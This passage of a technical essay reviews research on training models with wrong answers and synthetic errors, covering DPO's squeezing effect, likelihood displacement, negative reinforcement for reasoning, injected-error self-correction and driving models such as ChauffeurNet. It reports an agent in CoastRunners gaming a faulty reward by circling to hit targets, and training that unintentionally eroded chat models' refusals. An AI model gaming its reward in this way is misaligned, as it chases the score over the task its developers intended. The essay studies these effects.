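Jain and Kinber's results on counterexamples give a theoretical reason to expect errors found by search to be more informative. However, their teacher never makes a mistake, and a search can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 supposedly bad responses and 50 of them are fine. If the judge accepts 90% of the fine ones and 10% of the bad ones, the search will return 45 fine responses and 95 bad ones. The share wrongly labeled bad rises from 5% to 32%, because the search returns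 the responses that the judge accepts despite their label, and sometimes the judge is right.

It is therefore probably better to use errors found by search when someone independent can check them, and otherwise to use a recipe that gives reliable labels. Pathmanathan and Huang trained on their examples without human checks, but they recommend collecting a further round of human preferences. The half of their method that finds good responses the judge wrongly rejects also deserves wider use, because such responses are the natural remedy for over-correction and collections of invented errors don't contain any.

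### How realistic is realistic enough?

One possible test is whether people can tell invented errors from real ones. *SWE-Synth* (2025) showed a mixture of real and synthetic bugs to 11 people with Python experience, who identified the source correctly 55% of the time. Judging by the error counts, they made only 377 judgements in all, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. But a neural network can detect patterns that people miss, and a convincing bug can still be of a type that rarely occurs.

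*RXSynth* (2026), a collection of synthetic Java bugs, addresses both whether each bug is genuine and whether the whole set resembles the bugs found in production. It cites earlier work in which a small set of synthetic bugs, chosen because they resembled real ones, was better for training than a larger unfiltered set. In another case, training on the full synthetic set made the final model worse.

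Invented errors probably don't have to resemble real ones closely in every respect, though. CriticGPT's inserted bugs were more severe and better hidden than natural ones, and they still improved its reviews of natural bugs. But the easiest way to tell an invented error from a correct example needs to work on real errors too. If a language model plants the bugs, a developer can have the same model rewrite some correct programs without changing what they do, and label those as correct. Signs of editing then no longer predict the label, so the judge has to rely on other evidence.

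The mix of error types needs as much attention as the quality of each error, because CriticGPT learned not to flag the types its training set lacked. A few hundred real failures would show which types are missing. Results from He and colleagues suggest that it is worth collecting enough real failures to train on some and test on the rest.

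## How do wrong answers change a language model that is trained on them?

A language model's probabilities for all the possible answers to a question must add up to 1. When training makes one wrong answer less likely, other answers must become more likely, and some of those may be wrong too. A judge that learns from planted bugs doesn't have this constraint, because it only has to give bad code a low score.

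### Where the lost probability goes

The most direct way to train on a wrong answer is to lower its probability. Ordinary fine-tuning on a good answer minimises −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the answer. For a wrong answer, developers can flip the sign and minimise log *p*, which has no lowest value because it keeps falling as *p* approaches zero. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the usual convergence guarantees apply to minimising a well-defined loss, and that many of these methods just reverse the sign.

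Suppose a question has three possible answers. A is wrong and has probability 0.60, B is right and has 0.30, and C is wrong and has 0.10. The model computes these probabilities from three scores, called *logits*, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A gradient step of size 1 against C lowers C's logit by 1 minus its probability, which is 0.90. It raises each of the other logits by that answer's probability, so A's goes up by 0.60 and B's by 0.30.

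| Training | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One step against C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Four steps against C | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| One step against A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Four steps against A | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

Training steps against answer C eliminate it, but they also remove most of the right answer's probability. Answer A gains probability because it was already the most likely answer. Steps against A work much better, but only because the next most likely answer happens to be right. The penalty contains no information about which of the remaining answers is correct.

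An invented error that the model would almost never make is even worse. If its probability is one in a million, a step against it still raises A's logit by about 0.60 and B's by about 0.30. The right answer loses probability, even though the invented error had almost none to remove. Negatives for this kind of training should therefore be errors that the model actually makes, preferably often.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as draining probability from every response except the most confident one. The effect may explain a result that had puzzled developers. Ren and Sutherland report that running direct preference optimisation for too long, on responses that the current model did not write, makes even the desired responses less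 likely. A network shares its weights among all its answers, so real changes are messier than the ones in the table. But *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that several patterns from simple logit models like this one also appear when developers fine-tune real language models.

One remedy is to make the penalty depend on the model being trained. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the penalty on a failed answer by the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. A failed answer that the model being trained would hardly ever produce then has little effect.

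### What direct preference optimisation rewards

Pairing each wrong answer with a better one gives the lost probability somewhere to go. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, whose loss for one preference pair is

−log σ( β log [π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋)] ).

Here y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues treat each logarithm, multiplied by β, as a reward. The function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a number *p* between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of the chance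 that a person would prefer y₊. The loss is −log *p*, which Robometer also uses for its pairs of video clips. β controls how far the model should move from the frozen copy, because with a large β, a small change in the probabilities is enough to make the loss small.

The loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If training doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the rejected one's, the ratio grows by a factor of 4. The ratio grows by the same factor, and the loss is the same, if training halves the preferred response's probability and cuts the rejected one's to an eighth of its original value.

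Each training step pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight that shrinks as the model separates the pair better. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model's output can degenerate. But the weight shrinks slowly. With β at 0.1, it halves only when the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown about 59,000-fold. The ratio can grow this much for long responses because the probabilities of their words multiply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, traces squeezing to rejected responses that are too easy. The weight is often not small enough to keep these responses from significantly changing the model.

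In the three-answer example, a DPO pair would protect the right answer. A step that raises B's logit by 1 and lowers C's by 1 raises B's probability from 0.30 to 0.56. But that example lets each logit move on its own, whereas a real model computes the logits for similar answers from shared features. Suppose that one internal number measures how negative the reply should be, and that lowering it by 1 subtracts 2 from the logit for "Never", subtracts 1 from the logit for "No" and adds 1 to the logit for "Yes". Training can then widen the logit gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires, by lowering this number. If the probabilities began at 0.60 for "No", 0.20 for "Never" and 0.20 for "Yes", lowering it by 1 changes them to 0.28, 0.03 and 0.69, which makes "Yes" the most likely answer.

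Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call a fall in the probability of preferred responses during such training *likelihood displacement*. In each of ten runs, they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a different single prompt, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the answers that gained notably were variants of it, such as a lower-case "yes".

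Their larger experiment trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and in those cases a reward model picked the better one. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on new requests dropped by similar amounts.

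Razin and colleagues show mathematically that displacement tends to be worse when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses in similar ways. They used the model's internal states to score this similarity. Training on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses by this score raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement, so responses can have similar wording without causing it.

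Unlimited data would remove this error, so it comes from a coverage gap in the pairs. A pair of two refusals carries no information about whether the model should comply. If the pairs covered every kind of response, compliance would often appear as the rejected response, and the best solution to the DPO loss would match the target of reinforcement learning from the same preferences. The gap is dangerous because the loss doesn't directly penalize changes in the probability of responses outside the pair.

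### Near misses and the tenfold figure

Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly different responses, which seems to conflict with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that a model learns the most from plausible wrong answers. But Hamdan and Yuret used a different method. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on questions with correct answers and a second copy on the same questions with wrong answers, so the second copy learned to make wrong answers *more* likely. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted each option's log-probability under the second copy from its log-probability under the first, and picked the option with the highest result.

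Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 6,615 correct answers raised its accuracy on a set of school science questions from 60% to 66%. Adding the copy of the model trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. The claim that a negative example can be worth ten times as much as a positive one applies to a short phase of training, between about 64 and 256 examples. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of the correct answers added less than one point on average. The learning curve is much flatter outside that phase, so the tenfold figure can't be used to estimate the value of later negatives, such as the ten-thousandth.

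A few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already knew the answers, and that the negatives helped it separate true statements from plausible false ones. The system did about as well when the first copy was the original model, with no fine-tuning on correct answers. Even wrong answers from an unrelated test brought accuracy to 70%. That last result suggests that part of the gain may come simply from subtracting a second model's score, which could cancel the first model's preference for common phrases regardless of what the second model has learned about truth.

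This method never lowers an answer's probability, so it avoids squeezing. However, the two copies can't easily generate text together, and Hamdan and Yuret tested them only on multiple-choice questions. There is no good reason to expect the tenfold figure to carry over to DPO.

The conflict over similar responses is also smaller than it looks, because a good near miss must be both close to the right answer and definitely wrong. "Salt water" meets both conditions in the question about compounds, since it is close to "table salt" but wrong. A second refusal of an unsafe request is an acceptable response that lost a comparison, so in effect it has a false negative label.

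*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) supports this for written solutions. Its method trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with coherent reasoning by rewarding well-formed solutions that reach an incorrect answer. Training on these solutions beat every alternative tested, across three models and seven benchmarks. Simpler ways of choosing negatives often left the learner worse than it had been after ordinary reinforcement learning. The generated solutions mostly contained subtle errors of knowledge rather than obvious gaps in logic.

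### Blaming the right step

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain many correct steps, and penalizing the whole solution penalizes those steps too. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied how to target the penalty more precisely. They used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems and solutions in the style of the standard collections GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 8,000 to 128,000 of these problems and their solutions.

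Training on correct solutions alone improved the model slowly. Correct solutions that the 7-billion-parameter model had written itself were about twice as efficient as those from the stronger models, probably because they were easier for it to fit. But adding more of them for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. The program that selected these solutions checked only the final answer, so some contained irrelevant or mistaken steps, and the model learned these *spurious* steps as if they mattered. To confirm this, Setlur and colleagues took correct solutions and inserted steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer, while keeping the final answers correct. A model trained on these altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals.

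In one of their examples, 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, while 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives the price of an apple, $1. Adding the two equations is also valid algebra, but it doesn't help find either price and may keep the model from solving the problem. A checker that looks only at final answers would approve any solution that included this step and still reached the right answer.

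Such steps can be found by having the model finish the solution many times from each point. If 60% of its attempts succeed when they start just before a step and 10% succeed when they start just after it, the step has lowered the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Setlur and colleagues call this change the step's *advantage*. For each problem, they sampled wrong solutions from the model and found the first step after which its attempts usually failed. They then cut off the wrong solution at that step and used it in a preference pair with the correct one, so that training did not penalize anything after the mistake.

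Pairing whole right solutions with whole wrong ones gave no improvement over fine-tuning on correct solutions, even after Setlur and colleagues adjusted β. A model trained on pairs built around steps did as well as one fine-tuned on about eight times as many synthetic problems. This gain is real but smaller than it sounds, because extra correct solutions helped so little. On their fitted curves, eight times as much data reduces errors by about a tenth on MATH and a quarter on GSM8K. The eightfold figure also leaves out the computing needed to finish each solution many times.

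Training on the negatives undid some of the damage from the spurious steps. When Setlur and colleagues applied their method to the model trained on the deliberately polluted solutions, its accuracy rose by more than 6%. They also show that, under certain assumptions, DPO on pairs that share their opening steps has the same best solution as reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage.

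The method can identify bad steps only if the starting model's attempts tend to fail after them. In a small path-finding task, it worked well when it started from a model with little training, but failed when it started from one that had memorised the training answers, because the memorised trick let that model succeed even after bad steps.

### Teaching a model to notice its mistakes

Setlur and colleagues collected errors from the learner. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) made up errors instead, using a method close to Pomerleau's shifted road images. They took correct step-by-step solutions, replaced a step with a wrong one, and followed it with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the model on the admission and the correction but not on the error itself, so the examples were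 synthetic failure situations.

The experiments tested three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model trained only on clean solutions, while the other trained on a set in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. The errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. They raised accuracy on Sudoku by roughly 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

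The models had learned to correct the injected errors but often missed natural ones. Wu and colleagues gave them partial solutions that ended in either an injected error or a natural one made by the version of the model trained on clean solutions. On Sudoku, the model based on Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the injected errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct one, it often wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

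Unrealistic errors probably don't explain this result, though they did for some of the judges trained on planted bugs. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and drew 10,000 injected errors for the same step. At least 95% of the natural errors appeared among the injected ones, digit for digit, and many appeared quite often.

Wu and colleagues conclude that where an error occurs matters as well as its form. The injector placed errors at random, so most of them fell on steps that the model would have got right. A model can catch such errors by comparing the written step with the one it would have written. It cannot catch its own mistakes this way, because they are what it would have written. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the repeated wrong steps. If it is correct, injected errors would be poor training examples however closely they resembled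 real ones.

The study supports using the learner's own errors, in the places where it makes them. Wu and colleagues also suggest that their results help explain why reinforcement learning has been so effective at teaching self-correction. Their experiments compare only two kinds of supervised training, on small models, so they don't show that reinforcement learning would have done better on these tasks.

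### Learning from penalties alone

Reinforcement learning uses the learner's own errors by design. The model writes an answer, a checker gives it a reward *r* of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and training minimises

−Σ r(y) π(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*. In practice the training samples answers from the model, so an answer attracts penalties in proportion to how often the model gives it. In the three-answer example, A would come up six times as often as C. The average effect of penalising only the wrong answers, in one step of size 1, is to raise B from 0.30 to 0.38 and lower A from 0.60 to 0.52, while C stays at about 0.10. The harmful steps against C still happen, but the more frequent steps against A outweigh them.

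Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this by discarding either the right or the wrong answers during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a hard competition with only 30 problems.

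| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, produced nearly all the improvement in first-attempt accuracy. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers, which rewarding only right answers reduced. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained only on right answers solved fewer MATH problems than it had before training.

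Penalizing wrong answers must differ from rewarding right ones because of practical details, above all the small number of samples. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for right ones, and with unlimited samples and very small steps the two kinds of training would be identical. If a problem has several good solutions and the model happens to write one of them, a reward makes that one more likely and the others less likely. A penalty on a wrong solution spreads the probability over all other answers in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them. Zhu and colleagues give a similar account of how rewards narrow a model's output.

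The penalties worked because the model had already learned a great deal. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or reason at length first. Training on wrong answers alone raised its direct mode to 94.0% on MATH, close to its reasoning mode's 94.5%. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement. Hamdan and Yuret similarly found that a few hundred wrong answers enabled the model to use knowledge it already had.

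Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone, and they prevented the decline by giving right answers a small weight. They worked mostly with Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) later narrowed their claim, finding that training on only right or only wrong answers harms reasoning and that penalties alone help only certain models. A problem similar to likelihood displacement also occurs in GRPO, another standard method that uses both right and wrong answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that GRPO's penalties can leave correct answers barely more likely than before, or even less likely.

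*Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared tasks at which models were already strong with tasks at which they were weak. Where the models were strong, they could learn from rewards alone or penalties alone. On logic puzzles, where they were weak, rewards worked consistently better. The three-answer example shows why a weak model has to be trained on right answers. If the right answer B had started at 0.01 and the wrong answer C at 0.39, one step against A would have raised C to 0.58 and left B at 0.01.

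## Was it the simulated mistakes or the new penalties that taught a car to drive?

A car that steers badly has to continue from wherever the mistake took it, whereas a language model that gets one question wrong starts the next one afresh. Small errors are therefore much more serious for a model that learns to drive by *imitation*, which means predicting what an expert did in each recorded situation. A slight error moves the car towards the edge of the lane, where experts seldom drive. The model has few examples of what to do there, so its next error is likely to be larger and to take the car somewhere the model has even fewer examples of. He, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with delivery robots in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*. Their 50 hours of recordings by remote operators rarely showed a robot recovering from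 a drift.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step drive. If it recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.1 steps off course. If it never recovers, every step after the first error is also off course, and the average is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first average but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8. This is called *compounding error*, and it depends much more on whether the model can recover than on how well it copies the expert in ordinary conditions.

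One remedy, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, is to let the model drive and have an expert supply the right action for each situation it gets into. Another is to create those situations, as Pomerleau did for ALVINN by shifting camera images.

### Five versions of ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving model at Waymo on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous expert driving. A separate perception system turned the sensor data into a simple overhead map, with other road users drawn as boxes. The network used this map to predict the car's path for the next two seconds. Moving a car on such a map is much easier than altering a camera image convincingly.

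A model like this can learn to continue its own recent motion. An expert is already slowing down just before a stop sign, so the model may learn to stop only when it is already slowing, and then drive straight through when it is in control. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the past motion in half the training examples for every version. They then added other ingredients step by step:

- Version 1 only imitated the expert.
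- Version 2 also trained on perturbed paths. Software moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre forwards or sideways, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original destination. Each perturbed example had a tenth of the weight of a real one.
- Version 3 added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road.
- Version 4 halved the weight on imitation.
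- Version 5 instead ignored the imitation loss on a random half of the examples, which Bansal and colleagues call *imitation dropout*.

All five models could stop at signs and red lights and follow a lane. The harder tests each had 20 simulated scenarios. In one test, the car started off-centre and at an angle as it approached a bend. In another, it had to pass a parked car at four locations and five starting speeds.

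| Version | Recovered from the perturbation | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain imitation | Never | About half the time |
| 2. Perturbed paths added | At least half the time | About half the time |
| 3. Penalties added | At least half the time | About half the time |
| 4. Imitation at half weight | Always | About half the time |
| 5. Imitation dropped at random | Always | 10% |

Even without the penalties, the simulated mistakes taught the model to recover at lower speeds. The problem there was a gap in the data, since plain imitation would have worked just as well with unlimited examples of recovery. The penalties brought no clear gain in either test until the researchers also weakened the imitation loss.

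The perturbed paths help explain why. Some of them ran through other vehicles or off the road, and Bansal and colleagues kept these so that the model would experience collisions. But the imitation loss treats every path as a correct answer. When a path runs through a parked car, this loss rewards the collision while the penalty opposes it. More such examples would only strengthen both the reward and the penalty, so the objective had to change for these cases.

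The penalty also needed the examples. It is

(1/*N*) × Σ *B*(*x*, *y*) × *O*(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over the *N* points of the map, *B* is the predicted probability that the car will cover a point, and *O* is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. Experts don't drive into things, so once the model has learned to stay close to their paths, *B* is nearly zero wherever *O* is 1. The penalty is then nearly zero too, and has almost no effect on training. A perturbed path that crosses a parked car pulls the prediction onto the car, which gives the penalty something to correct for as long as training lasts.

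This explanation is convincing, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because no version had the penalties without the perturbed paths. The step that added the penalties also added a loss for straying from the intended route and two side tasks: predicting where other road users would go and identifying which areas were road. Some of the later improvement may have come from these additions.

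The difference between the last two versions is harder to explain. Ignoring imitation half the time and halving its weight give the same objective on average, so with unlimited training both versions should reach the same solution. Version 5's advantage near the parked car must come from how training proceeded, or from chance. Version 4 did better behind a slower car, where version 5 twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues report no repeat training runs, and 20 variations on a few situations aren't enough to show which version was better in general.

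They also ran an *open-loop* test, in which the model's output doesn't affect what it sees next, comparing predicted paths with expert paths on 10,000 ordinary test examples. Plain imitation had smaller errors than version 5, although it drove far worse, so a developer who relied on this test would have thrown away the improvements. The ranking changed on perturbed examples, where version 2 was more accurate than plain imitation.

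Version 5 later drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues concede that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They expected that the model would need to explore in simulation, using reinforcement learning, to handle busy merges.

### Letting the model make its own mistakes

Another Waymo team took that step with researchers from Google and Berkeley. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a model to maximise

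expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the expert's actions,

where λ sets the weight on imitation. The model drove in simulation and got into trouble by itself, so the penalties had something to act on without any perturbed paths. The reward covered only safety. It was zero while the nearest vehicle was at least a metre away and fell to −1 on contact, with a similar penalty near the edge of the road. Imitation had to supply everything else that makes up good driving.

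The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues ranked the recordings with a model that predicted whether an existing planner would crash or nearly crash in each one. They varied both the training method and the training data, which gives a cleaner comparison than ChauffeurNet's. A failure in the table is a 10-second segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. Route progress is the distance the car covers as a share of the expert's.

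| Method | Hardest 1%, trained on all data | Hardest 1%, trained on hardest tenth | All scenarios, trained on hardest tenth | Route progress, trained on hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 9.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 7.3% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.3% | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 3.7% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

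On the hardest scenarios, better-chosen data cut plain imitation's failure rate from 9.7% to 5.8%. Adding reinforcement learning without changing the data cut it to 3.7%, and doing both cut it to 2.6%. But narrower selection wasn't always better, since plain imitation trained on only the hardest 1% of the data failed 7.7% of the time.

The second row helps separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of driving experience. That method let the model drive in simulation but rewarded it only for behaving like the expert, and achieved about half of the improvement from 5.8% to 2.6%. The split is rough because the method also differs from the combined method in other ways. Over all scenarios, the second-row method did at least as well as the combined method and covered more of the route.

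The loss of progress is to be expected when the reward only penalises danger, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car got much further and was almost as safe, but a large reward made it less safe.

They also sorted 40 failures from each of two models by type. The combined method had 8 sideswipes and 2 off-road failures, compared with 16 and 8 for imitation in simulation. But it also had 7 collisions caused by moving into another lane, compared with none for the other model, and other vehicles ran into it 15 times rather than 6. The reward did not cover lanes. So penalised failures did fall, but the share of failures that the reward did not directly address rose. The rise in being hit is partly an artefact, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake for a car that behaved differently.

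### More examples, same objective

Several systems from 2026 show what added data can achieve when the model still learns by imitation. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added synthetic scenes to 85,000 real ones. The synthetic scenes came from a simulator that reconstructs real streets in 3D and renders what the cameras would see if the car took a different path. The method finds the kinds of scene in which the model drives badly and picks similar synthetic ones for the next round of training.

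On a difficult benchmark that scores safety, progress and comfort out of 100, one planner scored 24.4 when trained on real data alone. Adding 147,000 recovery scenes raised its score to 29.8, while adding 100,000 targeted scenes raised it to 33.3. The targeted set could also include a second type of synthetic scene, so the fairest comparison is between sets of equal size from the same pool. In that comparison, a different planner scored 29.5 with 50,000 randomly selected scenes and 32.4 with 50,000 targeted ones.

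Most of that benchmark's scenes are themselves synthetic reconstructions. On an easier test made of real scenes, the targeted scenes raised the first planner's score from 81.5 to 84.5. It reached 84.4 with 237,000 untargeted scenes, so on this test targeting mainly reduced the amount of data needed.

He, Ma and colleagues similarly trained their delivery robots on synthetic drifts. They estimated the depth of each video frame, built a cloud of coloured points from it, and rendered the view from a path that swerved away and came back. This cut the average prediction error over two seconds from 1.95 to 1.35 metres on perturbed videos, but only from 0.75 to 0.70 on ordinary ones. The perturbed test videos were made in the same kind of way, so the larger improvement probably overstates the method's benefit. In real trials the robot reached its goal 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an earlier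 model retrained on the same recordings, though the two models also had different architectures.

A much larger collection of failures produced a smaller gain. In *Judge, Then Drive*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose a path, criticise it in words and then correct it. Of its 12.9 million training paths, about 2 million were the model's own first attempts. The rest were expert paths that software had altered by changing the speed, pushing the car sideways or steering it into a collision. Without the critic, the model completed 70.6% of 220 simulated routes with no violations. Training the critic mainly on the model's own attempts raised this to 72.3%, and adding the altered paths raised it to 73.3%. The evidence for the altered paths is weak, because the last increase amounts to about two routes and the starting model's score varied by about 1.5 percentage points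 across three runs.

### Crashes without a right answer

A planner can learn from a synthetic drift by imitation because the constructed path shows how to get back, but a crash record contains no such path. For this reason, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave up imitation altogether in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, which used 1,902 crashes generated from written descriptions. They took a fixed list of manoeuvres from real driving, had a simulator score each one for safety, efficiency and comfort in every scene, and trained the planner to predict the scores. They discarded any scene in which every manoeuvre ended in a crash, so each remaining scene had at least one acceptable option.

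Wang and colleagues report a 56% improvement over earlier planners in dangerous scenes, with no loss in ordinary driving. But the 200 test crashes came from the same generator as the training crashes, and the new planner differed from the earlier ones in both its data and its objective. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such scenes more realistic by using a small set of real crashes, rather than hand-written rules, to choose how the other vehicles should misbehave. Driving models trained against the resulting scenes had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven tests.

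A developer can also reconstruct the missing answer. In *SafeAlign-VLA*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) searched recordings of ordinary driving for moments when the car would have collided within two seconds if speeds had stayed the same. They labelled the recorded path as negative and generated a safer one along the same lane by changing the car's speed. This marked about a third of the training scenes as negative. Many of those labels may be false, because human drivers often come within two seconds of a collision without doing anything wrong.

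Their ablation comes closest to answering the question about ChauffeurNet for a modern system. The starting model, trained by imitation, scored 87.8 out of 100. Training on the negatives and their corrections raised the score to 88.3, and ordinary reinforcement learning brought it to 88.5. Using the negative and corrected paths as reference points during reinforcement learning, together with a step that repaired poor attempts, raised it to 89.1. The steps that used the constructed pairs therefore accounted for 1.1 of the 1.3 points gained. The differences are small, and the researchers used the same scoring formula to choose the safer paths, reward the model and test it.

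In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the remedy from 2011 to supply the missing answer. A rule-based expert with access to the simulator's exact state monitored their model as it drove in simulation. If a collision was a second away, or the model failed to slow down or got stuck, the expert took over for two and a half seconds, demonstrating the right response to a mistake the model had actually made. The second before each takeover had no expert action to copy, so Gao and colleagues trained the model to produce a written warning instead. They then used reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the same scenes, with a penalty of 30 for each simulated moment of collision. Together, the new data and the new penalty raised the driving score by 4.93 points to 89.72 and the average time to collision by 11.76%.

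### When failures make a driver or a judge worse

Training that concentrates on failures can cost accuracy elsewhere. *FIRE-VLA* (2026) compares a failure-informed method with standard reinforcement learning, using about 24,000 sampled paths from each model. The standard method had the smaller median error, 0.55 metres against 0.60, and was still ahead at the 95th percentile. The failure-informed method was ahead only among the worst 1% or so, but those errors were large enough to bring its average down to 1.50 metres, against 1.85. Both were worse than the model trained by imitation alone, whose average error was 1.00 metre. Some of what the failure-informed training repaired was therefore damage from reinforcement learning. (These are distances from a reference path, so they have the same weakness as ChauffeurNet's open-loop test.)

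Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, used real crashes to help a model judge driving actions rather than to train one to drive. They converted about 1,400 official crash reports into descriptions from the driver's point of view and stored them with descriptions of normal driving. For each proposed action, GPT-4o received the most similar stored cases and classified the action as unsafe, safe, or reasonable (safe and probably what a good driver would choose). People had labelled 425 examples of each category.

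Without stored cases, GPT-4o was too cautious, recognising 72% of the unsafe actions but only 24% of the reasonable ones. With both crash reports and cases of normal driving, it recognised 53% of the reasonable actions but only 50% of the unsafe ones. Most of this change came from the crash reports, since with normal driving cases alone it recognised 27% of the reasonable actions and 68% of the unsafe ones. Patrikar and colleagues present the result mainly as an improvement in judgement. That is partly true for a car that has to make progress, but for a safety monitor the result is worse, because GPT-4o now missed half of the unsafe actions.

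They found that many of these misses occurred when no stored crash closely resembled the scene, and suggest that GPT-4o treated the lack of a match as weak evidence that the action was safe. A larger collection of crashes should reduce the problem. They also propose telling the judge when no similar crash has been found, so that it assesses what could go wrong before approving the action.

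## What happens when the training objective itself rewards the failure?

ChauffeurNet's imitation loss rewarded collisions only on the constructed paths that ran through other vehicles, but an objective can also reward a failure wherever it occurs. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that an agent that scored well would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

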